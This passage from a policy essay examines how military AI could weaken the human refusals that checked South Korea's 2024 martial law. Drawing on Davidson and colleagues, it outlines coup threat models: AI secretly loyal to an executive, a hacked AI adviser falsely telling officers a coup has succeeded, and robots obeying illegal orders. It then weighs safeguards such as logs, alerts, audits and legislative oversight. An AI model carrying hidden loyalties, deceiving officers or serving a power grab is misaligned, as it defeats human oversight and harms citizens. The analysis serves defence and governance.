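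The public also learned what the department was asking for because Anthropic refused. If the company had quietly accepted the new term, few people outside the government would have known that the old bans existed. The refusal also put some pressure on the companies that did agree. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government can replace one supplier with another fairly easily, but all the suppliers depend on a small number of skilled engineers, who can also refuse.

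## What is lost when machines replace people who could refuse?

Soldiers, like engineers, can refuse orders, and a ruler needs far more soldiers than engineers. The people who fly helicopters, block roads, cut power and guard prisoners can all say no, work slowly or tell a journalist. This check exists only because orders need people to carry them out. No statute creates it, and military law mostly works against it by requiring obedience. Replacing these people with machines could therefore remove the check without any change in the law.

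### South Korea's martial law

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. The National Assembly can end martial law by a majority vote of its 300 members, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping at least 150 of them from voting.

I-CONnect, the blog of a constitutional law journal, describes the next few hours. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Around midnight more than 200 soldiers arrived by helicopter. They broke second-floor windows and entered at about 12:45 a.m., while staff barricaded doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers on live television. At 1:01 a.m., with 190 members present, the Assembly voted to end martial law. The soldiers had been inside for only about 16 minutes, so even a short delay helped the lawmakers.

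Some units and commanders held back:

- Soldiers with orders to seize servers from the National Election Commission stalled, for instance by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. They left without taking anything, The Korea Times (2024) reported.
- Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told some of his troops to wait at the northern end of the Seogang Bridge.
- General Park An-su, the martial law commander, forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.
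- General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the special forces, said he had refused to issue live ammunition, according to The Washington Times (2024).

The Diplomat (2025) adds that the special forces failed to coordinate because of disobedience in the ranks. But other units went ahead. Prosecutors accused the commander of the 707th Special Mission Group of leading armed troops who broke into the building, then tried to enter the chamber and cut the power. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in August 2026 (최, 2026, *법원, '국회 봉쇄' 혐의 전 707단장 '징역 12년' 선고*).

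In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five senior commanders, including Park and Kwak, and sentenced them to between 9 and 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). One of them, Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command, had sent his soldiers in unarmed, and they used no direct force. The judges counted this in his favour, but they attributed the outcome to field commanders and soldiers who did their jobs passively, and to citizens who resisted (최, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, 2026). The judges found that Yoon had told Lee to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one at a time, and that Lee had passed on an order to drag them out.

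Kwak's case shows why officers' own accounts need checking. Three days after the event, he said he had defied a "clearly illegal" order to drag out lawmakers, as reported in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The court later found that he had played the leading part in sending troops into the Assembly and trying to block the vote. It gave him the shortest of the five sentences because he had cooperated with investigators from the start. Both accounts may be partly true, since a general can send troops to a parliament and then not carry out an order to drag lawmakers out.

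Officers who delayed have not been safe from prosecution either. One special prosecutor did not charge Colonel Cho, judging that his response had been passive or a refusal. In August 2026 a second team indicted him, arguing that he had helped to deploy the troops and had not promptly withdrawn them after the order to remove lawmakers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was a counter-terrorism drill and kept his men at the bridge to avoid a clash. The second team also indicted Hong Jang-won, the intelligence official who had disclosed the order to arrest politicians, the Korean news site Wikitree reported. Delay is useful on the night because a superior can't easily tell whether it is deliberate or due to confusion, but this may also be hard for a court to determine two years later.

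Yoon's drone operation before martial law met less resistance. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for ordering drones into North Korea in the hope of provoking an attack that would give him a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Drone crews do not have to push past lawmakers on live television, and they may not know what a flight is for. Refusal is a weaker check when an operation needs only a few people, working far from anyone who might object.

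### Why soldiers wait to see what others do

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. He argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they try to join whichever side they expect the rest to join, even if they prefer its opponent. A small group can win by making its victory look certain, which is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations. Singh found that senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, partly because they can call meetings and address the whole army.

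A simplified version of the choice shows what plotters have to change. Let *q* be a soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, *L* the loss from ending up on the losing side, and *c* the cost to the soldier's conscience of taking part. Joining has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, and refusing has an expected cost of *qL*. Joining therefore costs less when

*q* > 1/2 + *c* / (2*L*).

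If *c* is 40% of *L*, the soldier joins only if the chance of success seems higher than 70%. Plotters can try to raise *q*, or to lower *c* by persuading soldiers that the order is lawful. In Seoul, live pictures of lawmakers reaching the chamber probably lowered *q*.

An AI system built to obey its commander has no such threshold, because it risks no prison sentence and its obedience need not depend on who wins. If the remaining soldiers know that 300 drones will obey a general whatever happens, they will raise their own estimates of *q*, so machines can make soldiers less likely to refuse even in units that have no machines.

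### Three ways to need fewer followers

Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They argue that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They describe three ways AI could get around this, all of which assume systems that beat top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 they considered existing AI too limited to help much with a coup, but thought these more capable systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Their judgement of existing AI is now 20 months old, and is probably more out of date for planning and hacking than for robots.

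A head of state could openly demand military AI that follows his or her orders. The leader would then no longer need the consent of the soldiers and officials who now have to cooperate. This would require the most advanced drones and robots, able to do soldiers' work without soldiers, and the army would have to deploy them widely.

Military robots could end up obeying a head of state's illegal orders even if nobody planned a coup. In one scenario, an army threatened by a rival buys robots in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, and in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. The demand for loyalty can sound reasonable because the head of state often commands the army lawfully. For instance, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which he heads.

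**Secret loyalties.** A coup plotter has traditionally needed sympathisers inside the army, any of whom might reveal the plot. If the army's AI were secretly loyal to the plotter, the plotter would not need them and could be outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company is the most likely culprit.

In 2025, planting such a loyalty would have taken a developer a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably have noticed. The danger therefore depends on AI taking over most of the company's research, which would leave few people to notice. The loyalty would also have to survive the military's tests and audits, and the military would have to put the corrupted systems in charge of real force.

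A coup also needs planners, hackers, engineers, lawyers and propagandists. One person with exclusive access to the best AI could have millions of copies do this work, while opponents had only weaker systems. This assumes a large lead over everyone else, but not always an automated army, since the plotter might hack existing military robots or have automated factories build weapons in secret.

Davidson and colleagues also imagine a coup with ordinary soldiers. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it. It then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would do what seizing the radio station does in Singh's account, but each officer would hear the message from a trusted source. This scenario needs no robots, and Maven is already in wide use, so it seems the closest of these scenarios to present conditions. But officers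 also have phones and televisions, which in Seoul carried a different account from the president's.

The dangers can reinforce each other. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey orders could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the military's next model.

### Armies will stay mixed for a long time

Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup needs only part of an army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the others from intervening. Their concern therefore applies even if, as critics can object, no army is about to replace all its soldiers.

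Suppose a plan needs ten units, and each has a 0.8 probability of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace seven of the units, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. Three units still have people who could refuse, but the chance that at least one unit refuses has fallen from about 89% to 49%, because the plan needs fewer people to cooperate. Real units watch each other, as Singh explains, so one public refusal could lead several other units to refuse, and one success could lead the rest to join.

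The kind of work machines do matters as well as the number of units. The plan in Seoul was to carry lawmakers out of a room, which today's armed drones can't do. They could watch the roads or threaten to fire. But a president with only drones outside parliament would have had to choose between letting the vote happen and attacking the parliament, and the few people still involved might have refused to attack. An army of people and machines is therefore safer if people keep the jobs a coup depends on, such as holding prisoners and guarding the legislature.

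### Rivals will have AI too

A plotter's opponents may control other military services, and other countries will have AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities, but they worry about a monopoly or a long lead. Once AI speeds up its own development, they argue, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

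Older research on coups supports having rival forces. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), found that coups fail more often when a government has security forces outside the regular army that can resist them. But creating a new rival force can provoke the army into attempting a coup, and resistance can turn a coup into a civil war. Rival forces also offer less protection if they all buy their AI from one developer. Foreign governments are poorly placed to help, because a coup may be over in a night and an invasion to reverse it could do more harm than the coup itself.

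### Machines leave better records

Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. Soldiers don't leave a complete account of their orders and doubts. Other AI systems could search the automatic records for suspicious requests.

People also leave records. General Yeo In-hyung, who received the longest of the five sentences in Seoul, had written a memo that covered the arrest of 14 prominent people and the seizure of the election commission's servers. The court used the memo to show that he had prepared for martial law. But it convicted him 21 months after the event, and only because the attempt had failed. A record deters only plotters who expect to lose, because those who win can destroy or ignore it.

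Davidson and colleagues want military AI to alert independent people outside the chain of command when somebody asks it for help with a coup. This would be closer to what Hong did when he disclosed the arrest order. An alert works only if it reaches people who can act on it in time.

### Soldiers obey unlawful orders too

The commander of the 707th led his troops into the Assembly, and people have often obeyed worse orders. Won, in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, praises the Korean officials who resisted but writes that for people low in the chain of command, questioning orders is difficult and usually not even desirable. A model that refused every clearly criminal order might do better than a frightened 20-year-old conscript.

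That is a good argument for training models to refuse, but soldiers also have the advantage of differing from each other. Even if most obey, enough of them can stall to ruin a timetable. Copies of a single model are likely to make the same choice, so if a general finds a false story that works on one drone, it will probably work on all 300. Replacing soldiers with well-trained AI could therefore mean fewer crimes in ordinary times but a greater risk of every machine failing at once.

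### Refusal can defeat lawful governments

Human refusal is also dangerous, because officers can use it against an elected government. In March 1920 rebel troops marched on Berlin to overthrow the German republic. The army's leaders refused to fight them, and the government fled. But the coup collapsed within days because civil servants refused to work for the rebels and workers went on strike.

South Korea is trying to write a rule that separates good refusals from bad ones. Article 25 of its military service law requires soldiers to obey official orders. In November 2025 the defence ministry proposed letting them refuse clearly illegal ones without penalty. *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that opposition lawmakers feared soldiers would abuse the rule and disrupt the chain of command. In February the ministry offered a version with a right to object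 when an order's legality is in dispute. By June it was considering a system in which soldiers would first object, so that somebody could assess the order, and could then refuse in specific cases.

A right to object suits disputed orders that can wait, but on the night of December 3 an assessment could easily have taken longer than the 16 minutes between the break-in and the vote. Under any procedure, refusing to shoot unarmed people is easier to defend than refusing to protect a parliament, because there is usually more time to correct a mistaken refusal to shoot.

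Loyal guards can help a leader defy the law. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for using presidential guards to resist his arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Guards who refused him would have been helping the law, whereas machines built only to obey the president would have kept the police out for as long as he wanted.

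### Safeguards and who enforces them

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to prevent a coup. Few of the proposals work through engineering alone:

| Safeguard | Technical part | What institutions have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Divide control of autonomous weapons | Software accepts orders only from each officer's own group, or needs several approvals for a large one | Keep independent officers in those posts, and perhaps let a court veto unlawful orders |
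| Catch misuse spread over many sessions | Logs of requests and tools to search them | Compare the requests with each user's official duties |
| Prevent secret loyalties | Fingerprints of finished models, kept in several places | Divide development among separate teams and give outside auditors the code and data |
| Test the whole system | Attempts to remove the safeguards or plant a loyalty | Employ independent testers and delay deployment if they succeed |
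| Prevent exclusive access | Controls and monitoring for shared systems | Give legislators from all major parties, auditors and company staff access or oversight |
| Expose plots early | Automatic alerts | Protect whistleblowers and act on what they report |

The fingerprints come closest to a purely technical safeguard, though like signed updates they cannot show that a model's builders trained it honestly.

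Sharing access to a dangerous system lets more people misuse or leak it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share planning and strategy tools widely but restrict military ones and have several government bodies oversee them. They also advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Such a project might be easier to protect from spies, but the military would depend on one supplier, and perhaps nobody outside the project would be skilled enough to check its work.

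Dividing control of the weapons comes closest to preserving the check that worked in Seoul, because a general would need junior officers to use most of the drones. But far fewer people would be in a position to refuse than in an army of soldiers, and officers who owe their careers to the general are less likely to do so.

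## Can legislatures and courts oversee military AI?

Generals cannot lawfully replace a legislature or a court, as they can junior officers who might refuse an order. In the United States, Congress and the courts are also the main checks on the president, who commands the armed forces. Legislatures and courts need information and time to oversee a military, and both are often scarce when it uses AI.

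### What Congress can do

Congress's strongest tool is its control over spending. Under the US Constitution, the government may spend only what Congress has approved, and Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Congress could, for example, fund a drone unit on the condition that it never flies armed drones over American cities.

Congress can also write limits into statute, and a defence secretary cannot waive them unless the statute allows it. But a president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Lawmakers therefore attach limits to the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which presidents rarely want to lose. President Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

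Breaking these limits does not always have consequences. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier. Congress had forbidden spending on such transfers without 30 days' notice, which the administration did not give. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the Department of Defense had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted.

Congress can also demand reports and order investigations. The GAO's auditors work for Congress, so a defence secretary cannot dismiss them. The Defense Department's inspector general is closer to the evidence but easier to stop. The secretary can halt an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told, and the president can remove the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without the 30 days' notice the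 law requires. In September 2025 a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors never thought to ask about. US law protects soldiers and contractors' employees who report lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general. Officials can still delay a report, however. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although an inspector general had judged it urgent and credible. Automation also leaves fewer people who know about a plan and could report it.

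### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, explains in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) why overseers struggle with military AI. National security decisions already happen inside one black box, because the government classifies the evidence and outsiders can rarely challenge it. AI adds a second box inside the first, because even officials with full access to a model may not understand how it reached its answer.

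Suppose a drone unit strikes a house and kills a family. A member of Congress asks whether the strike was lawful, who was responsible and what the reasons were. The member can see the file, which most of the public can't, but it shows only that a model gave the house a 92% chance of being a headquarters. Neither the officer who approved the strike nor the company that trained the model can explain that number, so the member can't assess the reasons for the strike even with access to the file.

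One can object that human minds are black boxes too, since a general can lie about his reasons or misremember them. Auditors can also rerun a model's decision, which they can't do with a general's. If the army has kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, auditors can change one detail at a time and see when the 92% falls. This doesn't fully explain the model, but it might show that the model relied on an out-of-date map.

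Secrecy is therefore a more serious obstacle than opacity, because auditors can do a lot with an opaque model, but only if they have access to it. Deeks has suggested that Congress could regulate the riskiest national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action (secret operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge). The president must approve each covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees, and may not authorise one that breaks US law. A similar rule for AI would identify who decided to use a dangerous system. But the committees would hear mostly what the executive chose to tell them, and they couldn't discuss it in public.

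### What Congress required in the fiscal 2026 law

Congress has so far mainly asked for information. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the department must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section does not require an update if the department extends a waiver beyond that duration, so a temporary exception could last for years.

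Section 1061 builds on two older laws. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the department to brief the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 NDAA requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If the department has finished the revision that Trump ordered in June but not announced it, some members of Congress should therefore know about it.

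Section 1533 tells the department to set up a team to assess its AI models. The team has to write a standard framework covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. These were its deadlines:

- June 1, 2026, to set up the team
- June 1, 2027, to finish the framework
- January 1, 2028, to assess every major AI system the department uses.

Companies release new models several times a year, so the department may stop using some of today's models before anyone has to assess them. Congress also set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that a score written into law could soon be out of date, but they think Congress should have defined terms such as "governance structures" more fully.

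The definition of a major system is a bigger weakness. It covers only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year, and leaves out those still in research or testing. An AI model that directs 300 armed drones for 40 operators would not count, while a chatbot that helps two million staff write emails would, because the threshold depends on the number of users regardless of how many people a system could kill. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about the most powerful new models, which may be available to only a few users.

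Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing these systems, with safeguards to keep decisions with people and prevent misuse. It must also analyse how rival countries might use them.

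The committee has no budget or staff of its own. The law requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. It was required to start work by April 1, 2026, but there was no public sign by June 30 that it had, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The department had no duty to announce the start. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such requests matter because the committee continues until the end of 2027 but has nothing due in its last 11 months.

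None of these sections forbids a weapon or lets anyone outside the department block one. They would help Congress notice a pattern of misbehaving systems or careless waivers, but they would not stop a general's immediate order to fire on demonstrators. Even a waiver issued for that purpose could stay hidden for 30 days.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with its review process. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that

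- operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the department's testing office checks that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
- the department records failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

The draft bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

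The target records and the incident repository would help most with systems that don't work as intended. If one drone unit discovers that its model mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow, other units could find out before they use it in snow. Aviation has long relied on reports of near misses in this way. But units will report honestly only if doing so doesn't end careers. The draft's main inspectors may also be short of staff, since the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds.

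The duties to allow intervention and manual control could also be weaker than they sound. Bill text before Congress qualifies both with the words "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer might escape them by designing a weapon that nobody can recall. Like the directive, these duties would not restrain a general who misuses drones on purpose.

The committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and calls for a new robotics command. The human judgment rules came largely from a Democratic bill that the Republican majority accepted. They also include parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Another Democrat, Adam Schiff, had introduced a separate bill on the design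 and safety of autonomous weapons, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The House draft was less detailed. It gave the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and required procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Those procedures would make it harder for a commander to blame the software. A House Armed Services subcommittee's text paired the policy update with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

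Outside groups wanted Congress to go further. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued that the senators' efforts left important gaps in the protection of civilians. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for robust limits. The Senate draft also contained less about domestic surveillance than some of the Democrats' separate bills.

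Negotiators released a final text on December 8. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that it was 4,110 pages long and that the two houses still seemed to disagree about how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, and the availability of the testing office's annual reports. It is unclear whether the Senate's rules on human judgment, the incident repository and the nuclear ban survived the negotiations.

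Even a good law needs members of Congress who will follow up on it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes poor relations between Congress and the Pentagon, partly because of the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. On December 7, Democratic senator Slotkin (2026) proposed a joint committee of both houses with full power over AI, modelled on the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Specialists on such a committee could learn enough to ask better questions. But the nuclear committee became known as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

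### Why courts rarely hear these cases

A court order, unlike a report to Congress, can require the government to stop. American judges seldom issue such orders in military matters, for three main reasons.

First, courts tend to defer to the elected branches on military matters. In 1970 members of the Ohio National Guard shot dead four students at Kent State University. Other students asked the courts to supervise the Guard's training and weapons, but in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. The majority held that training and equipping a military force are matters for the elected branches. On that reasoning, a court would be unlikely to order an army to retrain its targeting model, though people injured by soldiers can sometimes still sue for damages.

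Courts are even more deferential about strikes abroad. In 2012 an American drone killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family in Yemen, one of them an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. Their relatives asked for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2017 because it considered the strike a political question that judges cannot decide. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but she doubted that anyone else would oversee such strikes and called congressional oversight "a joke."

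A second obstacle is standing, the rule that only someone with a concrete injury of their own may sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law. They lost because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages or was about to, which the government kept secret. AI makes injury harder to prove because a person stopped by soldiers at a roadblock may never learn that a model picked out their face.

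The third is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash. The government refused to release the accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the families saw it decades later, it described poor maintenance and, they argued, contained no real secrets. A government could use the same privilege to withhold a targeting model's error rate.

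These obstacles are lower when the victims are in the United States, know what happened to them and have a statute to rely on. They can also be lower for companies. In the two Anthropic rulings, the supplier had clear losses and written evidence, and judges were willing to examine a decision about military AI closely, although the courts disagreed about the result.

Courts can also punish people afterwards, as they did in South Korea. This is less of a threat to an American president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Officers who carry out a president's orders don't have this immunity, but the president can pardon them.

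### Military AI at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is the main US law against using soldiers as police. Under the Act, it is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to wilfully use any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to "execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The Act originally covered only the Army.

Courts have mostly asked whether soldiers took a direct part in police work, such as searches and arrests, or used force or compulsion on civilians. Lending equipment or sharing information is usually legal. The Act was written long before drones, but it is aimed at the person who uses the force, so a commander should not escape it by sending machines instead of soldiers. Its likely effect on AI varies a lot with who operates the system:

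| Use inside the United States | Does the Act forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Army drones disperse or detain demonstrators | Yes, unless another law allows it |
| Army drones do the same after the president invokes the Insurrection Act | No, if the president invoked it validly |
| National Guard drones act under a governor's command | No |
| Police operate a drone or an AI model that the army has lent them | Usually no |
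| Army analysts use AI to search data for a police investigation | Unclear, and it depends on how large their part is |
| The FBI or another civilian agency uses its own armed drones | No |

The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military to enforce the law at home. Its largest gap is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the armed forces domestically against rebellion or serious obstruction of the law. Courts have traditionally left the president to judge whether the situation calls for it. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not help much with malfunctions, because if a drone detains people through a software error, nobody has wilfully used it to enforce the law.

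The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute, and prosecutions under the Act are extremely rare. States have recently used the Act in civil cases instead. In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard members, under federal command, and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. California sued, and after a trial a judge ruled on September 2 that the troops had violated the Act, for instance by setting up roadblocks. The government appealed.

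That ruling came almost three months after the deployment. In October, another judge blocked a deployment in Illinois within days, and the Supreme Court left the order in place in December. Courts can therefore act in time if troops arrive slowly and in public, but a drone unit already based near the capital could reach a crowd before a lawyer could file a lawsuit.

### Logs as federal records

Courts and committees would oversee military AI more effectively with better evidence. Forethought proposes treating the logs of government AI as federal records, which the law already protects. Officials may not destroy federal records without the approval of the National Archives, and destroying them deliberately can be a crime. The logs would therefore still be available when an inspector, a court or a later government asked for them.

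Officials don't always obey this law. In March 2025 senior members of the Trump administration discussed air strikes on Yemen in a chat on the app Signal, with some messages set to disappear. The army could reduce this risk for AI logs by making them tamper-evident and giving copies of their fingerprints to the archives and the GAO. The records of the president and close White House advisers fall under a different law, which gives the president much more control over them while in office. A new statute would therefore have to cover AI that the White House uses directly.

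The outer black box also remains if only the department may read the logs. Congress could give cleared GAO staff the right to read a random sample each month, chosen by the GAO, with access to the exact version of the model that produced each log. Random selection matters because an army would choose examples that reflect well on it.

### Alerts that nobody can switch off

Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI alert people outside the chain of command in emergencies. The law already requires the Defense Department to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as lethal raids outside declared war zones. Officials write those notices, whereas an automatic alert would not depend on an official who had something to hide.

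Too many alerts would make the system useless. Suppose the military's AI systems receive a million requests a day and a filter wrongly flags one in 10,000. Overseers would get 100 false alarms a day. If there were one real plot a year, they would have to find it among 36,500 false alarms.

Alerts would work better for a few rare events that a computer can recognise with certainty. In a drone unit, these might include moving a geofence to cover the capital, replacing a keyholder, arming a drone over American soil or switching off a log. If such events happened 20 times a year, staff could call the unit about every one. The alerts should go to several recipients at once, including leaders of both parties, so no single person could suppress them.

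A president might object that the Constitution gives the executive control over military secrets. That objection has some force if the alert concerns an operation abroad, but much less if it concerns armed drones over Washington. A legislature that received the alert would still need a way to act. In Seoul, lawmakers could end martial law with a simple majority, but Congress would usually have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a rule in advance, such as one under which authority to operate armed drones in the United States expires after 12 hours unless both houses approve.

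### Germany's parliament

German law gives legislators more direct power. Since a 1994 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, the government has needed the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send troops on armed missions abroad. The Bundestag's budget committee must also approve each military contract worth more than €25 million, so legislators can question a particular weapon before the government buys it.

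The Bundestag elects a commissioner for the armed forces, who may inspect any unit without warning. Soldiers can complain to the commissioner without telling their superiors. The commissioner cannot give orders, but neither the chancellor nor the defence minister can dismiss the commissioner. A quarter of the defence committee's members can force it to open an inquiry. In the US Congress, the majority usually controls such investigations, and that majority often belongs to the president's party.

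German courts also hear cases that American courts would probably refuse. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. Nobody had used the law, and the people who challenged it had standing largely because they often flew. Relatives of the bin Ali Jaber victims also sued in Germany, because the United States relies on its air base at Ramstein for drone operations. They lost there too in 2025, but the Constitutional Court considered their arguments in detail and accepted that Germany could in some circumstances have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from serious breaches of international law.

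These powers also have gaps. Small purchases and software updates can fall below the €25 million threshold, even though a cheap update can change a weapon more than an expensive new airframe does. Consent to a mission doesn't determine which AI the army may use there.

### Does oversight cost too much speed?

Germany's experience supports the strongest objection to oversight, that it delays weapons an army needs. Its politicians argued for about ten years over whether to arm drones. The budget committee approved the weapons in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. If Hegseth is right that the fastest adopter of AI will win, any such delay is dangerous, especially against a rival like China, which has no independent legislature or courts to slow it down.

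But most of the American measures cause little delay. The department can issue a waiver first and tell Congress up to 30 days later. An incident repository takes staff time but may keep a second unit from repeating a failure. The steering committee's quarterly meetings don't delay any weapon. Prior approval by a legislature takes far more time, and a battlefield commander could not wait for it.

Legislatures can therefore reserve prior approval for decisions that are rare or slow anyway, such as creating a new drone command or letting it operate at home, and review combat decisions afterwards from protected logs. A rule that armed drones may not fly over the capital without parliament's consent would barely hinder an army in a war abroad. It would need an exception for defending the capital against an invader, with a short time limit so that a president could not use it to keep the drones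 there.

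## Can states verify limits on each other's military AI?

The worry that oversight lets a rival get ahead would be smaller if the rival accepted the same limits. But a government that gives up a useful weapon wants to know that the other side has given it up too. For some weapons, states have checked this through treaty verification, which mostly meant counting and measuring large objects. Inspectors have much less to count or measure in a military AI system.

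### Telling two missiles apart

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and permanently monitored the gates of a missile factory.

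The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one and had too long a range to be covered. The two were hard to tell apart because the SS-25, though longer, sat in a closed launch canister, and the Americans worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

The inspectors solved this with a neutron detector. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads side by side produce a different pattern of readings from a single one, so an inspector could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the equipment caused little disruption at the base. It also disclosed very little about how the Soviet Union built its warheads, which is a large part of why Moscow could accept it.

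The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a new missile, the 9M729, at forbidden ranges, which Russia denied. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister, but looking at a canister does not establish how far the missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August. Inspectors had been good at identifying and counting objects, but this dispute was about what an object could do, as most disputes about military AI would be.

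### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Chemicals are harder to control than missiles because many of them have peaceful uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons therefore visit civilian factories as well as military storage sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

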